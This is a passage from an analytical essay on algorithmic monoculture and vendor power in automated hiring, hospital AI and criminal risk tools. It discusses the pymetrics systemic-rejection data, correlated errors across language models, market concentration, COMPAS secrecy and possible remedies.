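3. An arbitrary rule provides none.
4. So it is wrong to exclude someone from many jobs by an arbitrary rule.

Machine learning can produce arbitrary rules by accident. One image classifier separated wolves from dogs based partly on whether there was snow in the picture, because many of the wolf pictures were from winter. A hiring model could similarly mark down everyone from a certain college because a few of its graduates in the training data had done badly.

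Creel and Hellman's remedy is to choose at random between models of similar quality. If one model screens out a qualified applicant, Alice, and an equally good model screens out another, Juan, employers that switch between them will sometimes consider Alice and sometimes Juan, with little loss of accuracy.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that sharing an algorithm doesn't increase the number of people without jobs. Their example has three candidates and two companies that each hire one person. A shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and candidate C gets no job in two of them. Two separate algorithms can produce 36 pairs of rankings, and C gets no job in 12 of them, which is the same one third.

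They also doubt that monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole racial group. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, a shared one is sure to exclude that group, while separate ones may not. But if no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, whereas several separate ones together might. They think the loss of information is a better objection to monoculture. A shared algorithm that combined many different ones could avoid that loss, but they aren't sure anyone could build one.

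Their count is a good answer to the claim that monoculture puts more people out of work. It is less convincing as an answer to the person excluded, because it covers only one round of hiring. If ten people compete each year for nine one-year jobs, and employers share a ranking that never changes, the same person is out of work every year. If the rankings are instead random and new each year, any given person's chance of missing out five years running is 1 in 100,000. Total unemployment is the same in both cases, but under the fixed ranking one person bears all of it. How closely real hiring resembles the fixed case depends on how often the ranking changes, and Hedden and Raghavan point out that companies regularly experiment with their algorithms.

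### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role played the games from how random people in pymetrics' database played them. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of a position's applicants.

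The study counts each missing recommendation as a rejection. That assumption is reasonable, since the positions received 2,404 applications on average and recruiters could hardly read them all, but it may not hold. When there are fewer applications, recruiters may shortlist people from the bottom half of a ranking 18% to 31% of the time, according to other research that Bommasani and colleagues cite. The records don't show who got an interview or a job.

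Systemic rejection occurs when an applicant is rejected for every position he or she applied to. It happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of people who applied to ten. If each application had a 41.8% chance of rejection, independent of the others, the chance of systemic rejection would be about 3% (0.418⁴) for four applications and about 0.02% for ten.

This arithmetic is rough because some positions are choosier than others, and some people apply mainly to choosy ones. The paper's own baseline therefore uses each position's rate. For someone who applies to k positions that recommend shares s₁, s₂ and so on of their applicants, it is

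chance of systemic rejection = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

The baseline is the chance that every position would reject its applicant if a different, randomly chosen person had applied to each. Actual systemic rejection was higher than this at every number of applications. However, about 84% of applicants applied only once and only 522 applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% figure for ten applications represents about 21 people. The figure for four applications is more reliable, because 35,712 people applied to four positions and roughly 3,600 of them got no recommendation.

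Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that were each used by more than one employer. An applicant rejected by one of those employers was bound to be rejected by the others using the same model. However, few applicants were assessed by the same model twice. Most people with several rejections had been assessed by different models using the same game results, because pymetrics kept the results for 330 days and reused them. Someone who played badly because she had a cold would have been judged on that performance by one employer after another for almost eleven months. Letting applicants replay the games sooner would give them a fresh chance even if no employer changed vendor.

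### A comparison with invented applicants

Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Kline and co-authors to find out whether repeated rejection is just as common without a shared vendor. Between 2019 and 2021, Kline's team sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and other key details as coming from one person.

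| Number of applications | Rejected everywhere | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 6.4% |

For small numbers of applications, the rates are higher than at pymetrics because only about a quarter of these applications led to a call from the employer. The differences from the baseline are small enough to be due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra systemic rejection at pymetrics may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

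The comparison doesn't fully support this. Kline's team designed the fictitious résumés to be about equally appealing, so companies had little reason to agree about which applicants were weak, but some real applicants are stronger than others. Suppose half of them are strong and face a 20% chance of rejection at every employer, and the other half are weaker and face a 63.6% chance. The average rejection rate is still 41.8%. But even if employers decide independently about each person, about 8% of those who apply to four positions will be rejected by all four, nearly as many as at pymetrics. Good recruiters working independently could therefore produce that pattern.

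Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants' quality or of how well the models predicted performance. Their data therefore show that the same people were rejected repeatedly, but not that the software was wrong about them. Researchers could test this better by sending the same real applicants through several vendors' tools and then tracking their job performance.

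### Applying more widely

Because the models always give the same result for the same input, Bommasani and colleagues could also examine how applicants would have fared if they had applied elsewhere. They had pymetrics score a random sample of 1,000 people with 495 models, which produced results for 939 of them. Even the least successful of these applicants was recommended by 52 models, or about 11%.

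Nobody applies to 495 kinds of job, so the researchers also tried a more realistic version of the analysis. They linked each person to the models used for jobs that similar applicants had applied to, which raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew random selections from those models. Applicants needed 25 applications before systemic rejection fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 under the independence baseline.

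This is some way from the total exclusion that worries Creel and Hellman, but the average doesn't show how much applicants' chances differ. If the least successful applicant picked 25 of the 495 models at random, she would have about a 6% chance of getting no recommendation. A recommendation only put an applicant in the pool that recruiters considered, so she would need more applications to get an interview. Someone who can't move house or spare a few evenings to fill in forms may not be able to apply for 25 suitable jobs.

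### Racial gaps that disappear in the totals

In US employment law, adverse impact means that one group is selected at a markedly lower rate than the most selected group. Under the "four-fifths rule", regulators look more closely if the ratio between the two rates is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold.

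Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately and found that 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to such positions. If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have been recommended.

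Totals can hide such gaps by combining positions that have them with positions that don't. Suppose ten positions each have 100 Black and 100 white applicants. For nine positions, the algorithm recommends 60% of both groups. For the tenth, it recommends 30% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, so the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.5. Across all ten positions, it recommends 57% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, and the ratio is 0.95.

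These findings are firmer than those on systemic rejection because adverse impact can be measured without knowing applicants' quality. They also correct for the positions that would be flagged by chance when hundreds are tested. Without that correction, the share for Black applicants would be 17.6%. But about 60% of applicants gave no information on race, and the study left out positions where too few did. Adverse impact also doesn't prove illegal discrimination. It can start an investigation, in which an employer may show that its test serves a real business need, and *Mobley v. Workday* may decide whether the vendor can also be held liable.

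### Audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for bias and to publish a summary of the results. A vendor can give the auditor data from many employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge the data before comparing groups. An audit of pymetrics done this way would have found every racial group above the four-fifths threshold, even though there was an adverse impact on Black applicants for one position in ten.

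Auditors could test each position instead, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend, but in positions with few applicants, even large gaps may not be statistically significant. If an algorithm recommends 40% of 30 Black applicants and 60% of 30 white applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.67, but the gap is not significant. It would be significant with about 50 applicants in each group. Auditors could partly solve this by pooling positions that use the same model, and by publishing the ratio for positions with few applicants with a warning that the gap may be due to chance.

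A more basic weakness of the law is that employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. It applies to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, so an employer can argue that its recruiters look at the score but make up their own minds. When an employer has published no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or believes that the law doesn't apply, a situation that research cited by Bommasani and colleagues calls "null compliance". Colorado's presumption that a score influences the recruiter who sees it would make it harder to argue that recruiters decide independently.

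### Language models and shared mistakes

The pymetrics records end in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. Employers can now choose among many language models, but this may not solve the problem of monoculture if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. The study had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, and compared a quarter of the ratings with human ratings.

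The models tended to depart from the human ratings in the same direction. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these departures was about 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. More accurate models had more similar errors. Some of the similarity may come from the human ratings, because if a human misjudged a résumé and the models got it right, the models would all appear to make the same error. Exam questions with known answers avoid this problem. On one set, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random.

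Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers that were filling the same kind of job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If employers ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. If all of them used one model, they would interview the same people, and 75% would get none. When each employer picked a model at random, as might happen in a market with many suppliers, about 20% still got none. Some of that 20% were probably poor matches for the job, and a human recruiter might have turned them down too.

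A second simulation, in which employers competed for applicants, broadly supported the theory. Among the arrangements with language models, employers hired the fewest top applicants when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a leading company's latest model. These models made more similar mistakes than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. As Peng and Garg had predicted, extra applications helped applicants less under monoculture. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when employers ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used one model.

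Similar training may be one reason for the agreement. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten open models before and after post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Each model chose between two invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted that candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the candidate less than half the time.

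| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates excluded | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded demographic group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded demographic group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

If the models had decided by tossing coins, they would have excluded about 1% of candidates. Most of the increase came from models agreeing more about candidates' skills, degrees and past jobs, which employers would presumably welcome. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older candidates. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of candidates over 45 and 14.5% of those under 35. They tended to favour Black and female candidates, so an audit limited to race and sex would have missed that older candidates fared worst.

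These figures aren't an estimate of how many people language models keep out of work. All ten models compared each candidate with the same single rival, so someone paired with a stronger rival could be excluded here and do well elsewhere. The models were also fairly small and were given short lists of facts instead of full résumés.

It is also unclear how much agreement between models is too much. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), two of whom had helped write the earlier papers, reanalysed the exam questions that Kim and colleagues had used. They allowed for differences in difficulty, since even independent models would tend to fail on the same hard questions. Much of the apparent monoculture then disappeared, and some pairs of models even seemed to agree slightly less than expected. But this method can also hide real monoculture, because if all the models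 in a test share a weakness, the questions they get wrong will simply look hard. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, and they looked alike only after the researchers added models from other companies.

They didn't test hiring, but an unusual résumé could be like a hard question. If ten models reject a woman because they share a flaw in how they handle career breaks, she would benefit from an employer that uses a different method. If her résumé is simply confusing, ten independent recruiters might reject it too, and rewriting it would help her more. The simplest way to tell which is happening would be to give the same résumés to experienced recruiters at different companies and see whether they reject the same people as the models do.

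## Arguments about the power of vendors and AI providers

Ten language models can reject the same applicant without anyone having planned it. But each model and each screening tool has an owner, who can change the results for thousands of people by changing the software. Critics object to that power as well as to the mistakes. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A few companies supply the tools that employers, hospitals and courts use to decide about people.
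2. By designing the tools, these companies settle questions that employers, doctors and judges used to settle.
3. Deployers can't inspect the tools or easily replace them.
4. Applicants, patients and defendants can't contest what the companies have settled, or avoid it.
5. Power over people is undue if neither they nor anyone who answers to them controls it.
6. So the companies have undue power.

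The factual claims hold up much better in some fields than in others. The moral claim about undue power needs a theory behind it.

### What makes power undue

These arguments usually draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of domination, set out in *Republicanism* (1997). A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere in their life and they have no effective control over that power. Pettit argues that a slave is unfree even if his master is kind and never beats him or gives him an order, because the master could start tomorrow and nothing would stop him. Domination ends when laws, courts or votes force the powerful to respect the interests of the people under them.

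Suppose a vendor's model ignores the two years that Ana, the payroll applicant, spent caring for her father. An update next month could count them against her, and she and the employer might not notice. On Pettit's account, she has a complaint even before any such update. How serious it is depends on whether discrimination law, the employer or a competitor would stop the vendor from making that change.

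Unlike the master, the vendor doesn't know of Ana and can't single her out for mistreatment. That makes its power less frightening, but a legislature doesn't know of her either, and people still reasonably want control over legislatures.

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, proposes measuring such power by its degree (how much the holder can change in someone's life), scope (how many parts of that life it touches) and concentration (how many people one holder affects). A hiring vendor's power has a narrow scope, but it may affect millions of people. Lazar's own example is COMPAS. The chief executive of its maker, Northpointe, can influence bail decisions across many US jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Previously, nobody could do this without going through legislatures or courts.

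Lazar thinks good results can't fully justify power of this kind. The holder must also use it properly, by applying consistent rules, giving reasons and letting people contest them, and must have the authority to hold it. An accurate risk score that defendants can appeal would still fail the authority requirement if no public body had approved its value judgements.

A common objection to concerns about vendors' power is that people consent to it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power* describes this objection for digital platforms, which people can leave if they dislike the rules. The objection is much weaker for decisions in hiring, healthcare and criminal justice. A job applicant chooses to apply to an employer but may never learn the vendor's name, and a defendant can't move his case to a court that uses different software.

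A better objection is that employers could reject applicants arbitrarily before hiring software existed. If that was domination, the vendor may have taken over some of the employer's power without increasing the total power over applicants. The applicant is worse off only if the vendor's power reaches further than any one employer's did, or is harder to control.

### How many suppliers there are

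Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. US authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

The available figures for hiring mostly cover applicant-tracking systems, which employers use to store and sort applications. Jobscan's *Applicant Tracking System (ATS) Usage Report* (2026) identified the system used by 487 of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest US companies by revenue. Just over 40% of the 500 used Workday and 12% used SAP's SuccessFactors. Among 13,130 companies whose job adverts people had checked with Jobscan's tool since 2016, Greenhouse led with 19.0%, followed by Workday with 17.5%, Lever with 15.6% and iCIMS with 14.4%. The top ten vendors together had only 51.1% of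 the worldwide market by revenue in 2024, according to Apps Run the World's *Worldwide Applicant Tracking Systems Software Market Forecast 2024-2029, $M*.

Hospitals depend on a few companies for electronic health records. Epic served 43.7% of US acute-care hospitals, with 56.9% of the beds, in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment* puts Oracle Health's share at 21.9% and MEDITECH's at 14.7%.

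The table gives index values calculated from these shares, shown as ranges because the smaller suppliers' shares are missing. The low end assumes many tiny suppliers, and the high end assumes the fewest consistent with the figures.

| Market | Largest supplier | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant tracking, worldwide revenue | iCIMS, 10.7% | under 600 |
| Applicant tracking, 13,130 companies | Greenhouse, 19.0% | 1,120 to 1,560 |
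| Applicant tracking, Fortune 500 | Workday, about 40% | 1,780 to 2,340 |
| Health records, US acute-care hospitals | Epic, 43.7% | 2,610 to 2,850 |

So "a few companies" accurately describes the vendors of hospital records systems, and perhaps of hiring software at very large employers, but not of hiring software in general. If Ana applied to five random Fortune 500 companies, the chance that at least two used Workday would be about two in three. At smaller firms, she would encounter a wider variety of hiring software.

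However, an employer can use Workday only to store applications, and score them with assessments bought elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues cite a figure for HireVue, an assessment vendor: as of May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used its algorithms. That shows wide reach, but not how many applicants HireVue scored or how much employers relied on the scores.

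Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 80% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 got some of it from the company that sold them their records system. About half used models from other vendors, and half had developed their own. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that in 2025 74% used models from their records company, 68% used models from other vendors and 55% used their own. The drop from 80% to 74% may not be real, because the earlier survey asked only about AI built into or launched from the records system.

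Many hospitals get AI from a mix of sources, which is evidence against the view that records vendors have simply captured them. Among hospitals that used AI to read medical images, 73% got it only from sources other than their records vendor. But Richwine and colleagues think that "self-developed" AI is mostly commercial models that hospitals have adjusted, for example with custom instructions. Those hospitals would still rely on an AI provider, even if they don't rely on their records vendor.

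### Concentration among AI providers

If many vendors build their hiring tools on the same few models, the market could be more concentrated than it looks. The economic reason to expect this is that training a leading model is expensive, while serving one more customer costs little. Suppose training costs $1 billion and 100 million people want the service. One company serving all of them needs to recover $10 from each customer, while five companies that each train their own model and split the market equally need to recover $50.

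*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), by Jai Vipra and the economist Anton Korinek, argues on such grounds that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. Vipra and Korinek also worry that a provider could extend its position into the products built on its model. A provider that sold its own recruitment tool, for example, could charge rival vendors more for access. In a later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), they describe fierce competition among the leading developers but still see pressure towards concentration.

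Competition authorities have focused on the links between companies. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same large technology firms in 2024. A US Federal Trade Commission staff report of January 2025 warned that deals between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for developers to switch. Neither authority was studying hiring or medical tools.

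*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) provides newer, more detailed data on the links. The researchers used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, such as news articles and press releases. Among 3,677 companies, the best-connected 10% had 80% of the ties, but that 10% is about 370 companies, so the concentration is less extreme than it sounds. The researchers began by searching for 36 model developers by name, so those developers were bound to look central. The data count relationships regardless of size, so a small pilot project can count as much as a billion-dollar contract.

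Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but not all of their measures support this. The share of ties held by the top 10% has grown. The number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI has also grown, which would normally suggest less concentration. Part of the second increase may come from new companies entering the data.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found Microsoft named as an AI vendor in 98 company annual reports from 2025, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38. Only 19.2% of reports mentioned a vendor, and 65 referred to an outside provider without naming it. If a company doesn't name its vendor, someone it turns down can't find out from its annual report whose model it used.

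### Who settles what

Suppliers sometimes make choices that look technical but decide who gets help. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm for finding patients who needed extra care. The algorithm used past spending on patients as a measure of how sick they were. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm passed over many Black patients who should have qualified. If a doctor had openly said that the sickest patients are the most expensive ones, colleagues would have disputed it. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

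Deployers also decide a lot, which is one of the stronger objections to the claim that suppliers have taken control. Pymetrics' clients chose which employees the model learned from and could see its results as red, yellow and green or in five tiers. Courts and local officials make similar choices about COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment. An employer that buys a ranking of 10,000 applicants still decides whether to interview 200 or 2,000 of them.

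But the threshold sets only how many applicants get through, and the vendor's model ranks them. If a flaw in the model puts Ana 9,000th, she misses out under either policy, and the employer could notice the flaw only by reviewing applicants it had already screened out. Deployers' choices therefore give them real power over applicants but not much control over the vendor.

### The secrecy of COMPAS

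The claim that deployers can't inspect their tools is most clearly true of COMPAS, Northpointe's risk-rating tool. In 2016 a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had served 26 years. He had trained service dogs for wounded veterans and had no disciplinary infraction in ten years. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) reports that the board cited a "high risk" rating from COMPAS. Neither Rodríguez nor the board knew how Northpointe had calculated the rating.

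In *State v. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) records an expert's testimony that a sentencing court doesn't know which population COMPAS compares a defendant with, or even which state that population comes from. Chan (2024) explains that the defendant, Eric Loomis, couldn't tell how much an error in his answers would have changed his score, because trade secret law kept the source code from him.

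A later case, *Flores v. Stanford* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2021), shows that a court can order a vendor to disclose information it keeps secret. Eight people sentenced to life for crimes they committed as juveniles sued New York's parole commissioners, arguing that the board used COMPAS without knowing how it treated youth. One of them, L'Mani Delima, was convicted at 13. By 26, according to the complaint, he had a high score for violence and had been refused parole three times. The judge ordered Northpointe to hand over its comparison data and the statistical models behind two of its scores. The company then tried to keep them from the plaintiffs' expert, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, saying that her access would threaten its "very existence".

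Rudin, a prominent critic, had said publicly that there should not be a business model for COMPAS. The judge still let her see the material because she had never worked for a competitor and had agreed to keep it confidential. The plaintiffs could not see it, and their lawyers could not discuss it with them. The order therefore helped to test the tool in court but gave Delima no way to check his own score.

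Northpointe pointed out in its defence that seven of the eight plaintiffs had favourable COMPAS scores when the board refused them parole. The board plainly had more power over them than the company did.

Secrecy also makes litigation harder outside criminal justice. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) argue that even people with good claims often settle or lose because the decisive evidence is in proprietary models, logs and databases. Such cases are hard to count because nobody outside the company knows what the missing evidence would have shown.

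### Testing and replacing a tool

A deployer can check whether a tool works without seeing its source code, by comparing its predictions with results. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, and 57% had tested all or most of them for bias. Employers can't make this comparison for applicants they reject, because they don't see how those applicants would have done the job.

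Many hospitals evidently didn't test vendors' models well enough. Hundreds used Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. *Augmentation or erosion* explains that doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily tell how well a model performs overall.

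Replacing a records system is hard. Epic lost one customer in 2025 and gained 77 hospitals. Only two large health systems chose a new records vendor for the whole organisation that year, and both chose Epic. Satisfied customers would also stay, so the figures don't prove that hospitals feel trapped. Still, a hospital that dislikes one prediction model is unlikely to replace its records system because of it, but it can switch the model off or buy another, as many seem to do.

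General AI models are much easier to swap, partly because they keep getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of answering a PhD-level science question at a set level of accuracy fell from about 30 cents to 0.04 cents. If screening a résumé cost as much as answering one of those questions, the cost of screening 10,000 applications would have fallen from $3,000 to $4. A provider can't exploit vendors for long when a rival can do the same job at the lower price.

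Downloadable models further reduce AI providers' power over vendors. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are public, so a vendor can download them and keep the same version for years. The developer can't raise the price of that copy, withdraw it or change it overnight.

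These are strong objections to the idea that AI providers have a lot of power over vendors, but they are less reassuring for applicants. Ana can't choose the model, and a vendor that changes its model every few months to save money may make her treatment less predictable. Public weights don't explain a rejection either, since they consist of billions of numbers. And the model's price may be a small part of the cost of switching if the vendor has to repeat its bias audit and the employer has to retrain its recruiters. The congressional report warns that removing Chinese models later would take years, which suggests that free models can create dependence too.

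### Rules that AI providers write

AI providers also have more direct power, because their terms of use restrict what customers may do. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit automating high-stakes decisions "without human review" in sensitive areas, including employment, insurance, medicine, credit, migration and law enforcement. Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a "qualified professional" to review advice or decisions that affect individuals in areas such as healthcare, insurance and employment before anyone relies on them. It also forbids customers from using Anthropic's models to decide on parole or sentences.

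These rules resemble the laws on human review, and in places without such laws they may be the only rules that apply. They are also global, so a company can restrict employers in a hundred countries at once by adding a sentence to its terms, without a vote in any of those countries.

The companies enforce the rules themselves by monitoring how customers use their models and closing accounts. But a provider may see only a résumé go in and a score come out, not whether a recruiter then read the application. The terms also define a proper review in less detail than Colorado's law does, so twenty seconds with a résumé might well pass. Anthropic has said that its requirements for high-risk uses cover outputs that consumers see, which may leave out a ranking that only recruiters see. Ana presumably can't enforce the contract between the employer or vendor and the provider, because she isn't a party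 to it. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers may have agreed to different terms or hardly any, and the model's developer can't monitor how the company uses it.

By Lazar's standards, these rules have a good purpose but weak authority behind them. A ban on using a model for parole decisions may protect prisoners from a careless board. But it also lets a private company decide how a public body may use a leading technology, and the company could lift the ban next year if it wanted the business. The parole board can go to another supplier, so the provider has less control over parole than over its own product. That would change if every leading provider adopted the same rule.

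### One supplier is easier to audit

Defenders of concentration can point out that mistakes are easier to find when many organizations use the same supplier. The test of Epic's sepsis model served as a warning to hundreds of hospitals. The audit of the spending-based algorithm, using records from one academic hospital, exposed a flaw in a product sold to many. Bommasani and colleagues could study 156 employers by getting data from one company. If those employers had all relied on their own recruiters, researchers would have needed 156 agreements and still could not have rerun the recruiters' decisions.

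Correction can be just as efficient. If a vendor stops marking down applicants who cared for a relative, those applicants benefit at every client at once. Persuading thousands of recruiters to do the same could take years.

The reply is that a single dominant vendor has this advantage only if outsiders can get access to its product. Pymetrics agreed in writing that it couldn't edit, restrict or veto the research, but it had no duty to share anything. The researchers also had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and their access ended in December 2025. Northpointe resisted disclosure until a judge ordered it. An unaudited monopoly is worse than several unaudited vendors, because its mistakes affect everyone and there is less to compare them with. The danger of a dominant supplier therefore depends heavily on whether outsiders can test its product.

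### The state as a rival holder of power

The clearest example of someone changing a tool to get the answers they wanted comes from a government agency, although critics of vendors often want the state to take back control. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk assessment tool to help decide whether to detain people during their immigration cases. The tool used to recommend either detention or release. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the release recommendation in 2017, though officers could still override the tool.

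The New York Civil Liberties Union, which sued the agency, said that ICE's New York office had released about 47% of people rated low-risk before mid-2017 and about 3% afterwards. The software change can't explain the whole drop, since the administration had also adopted a much harsher detention policy. But the drop does show that a formal right to override the software has little effect when superiors have made clear what they want. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the New York office to stop its blanket denials of release.

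This could have happened without a greedy vendor, and market share wouldn't have predicted it. An immigrant in detention is subject to far more power than an applicant who misses out on an interview. In principle, elections and courts also make the state easier to control, and a court did eventually step in here. But many of the people ICE detains can't vote, and two or three years is a long time to wait for a judge.

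*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to people, who could gradually lose control over them without a coup or an AI rebellion. A hiring system that needs neither recruiters nor many employees would be a small example.

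Critics reply that people could defend their interests with AI systems that follow their instructions. They also argue that political rights don't depend on economic usefulness, since pensioners keep the vote and often benefit from it. The other side answers that pensioners live in states that still need other people's work. Evidence from present tools can't settle the disagreement, because these tools mostly sort people for institutions that still depend on human labour.

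### Remedies

Each proposal for limiting the power of suppliers weakens a different claim in the argument against them.

| Remedy | Claim it would weaken | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor liability | Affected people can't contest the vendor's choices | Plaintiffs need evidence that vendors hold |
| Access for researchers | Nobody outside can inspect the tool | Finding a flaw doesn't oblige anyone to fix it |
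| Several suppliers | A few companies supply the tools | Different tools can share mistakes |
| Public tools | Private companies settle public questions | The state can misuse its own tool |
| Limits on use | Companies have this power at all | People lose the benefits of good tools |

Liability would give a vendor a reason to look for discrimination before someone sues. *Mobley v. Workday* may establish that liability for US hiring. But if Cen, Ismael and Zheng are right about evidence, liability will work poorly without a right to see how the tool behaves. This makes access for researchers more valuable than it seems, since they can use the same data to support a lawsuit, warn employers and show a vendor what to fix. The pymetrics agreement is a usable model, especially the clause that denied the company a veto. A regulator would have to make such agreements compulsory, because the vendors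 with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

Having several suppliers helps employers bargain and makes systemic rejection less likely if the tools really differ. It does less to reduce domination, because an applicant who faces twenty vendors and can question none of them is subject to the power of twenty companies instead of one, although one of them may treat her better.

The case for public tools is strongest in courts. Rudin argues that publicly available algorithms predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. If so, COMPAS's secrecy protects Northpointe's business without giving judges better predictions. The Public Safety Assessment already lets a defence lawyer check every point. Publication wouldn't have prevented what ICE did, but if agencies had to announce changes to their tools beforehand, the dispute would have started a year earlier. Publishing a large language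 model achieves much less, and the right to test it on thousands of invented applicants would be more useful.

Limits on the use of these systems go furthest. In the abstract of his *Mala and Solomon Kamm Lecture in Ethics, Harvard University (Video)*, published by MINT Lab, Lazar says that sometimes the task is simply to eliminate a new form of power. California took a step in this direction by banning insurers from letting software refuse medical care. A similar ban in hiring would also hurt applicants whom the software would have picked but a tired recruiter would have missed, because every offer to one applicant is a refusal to another.
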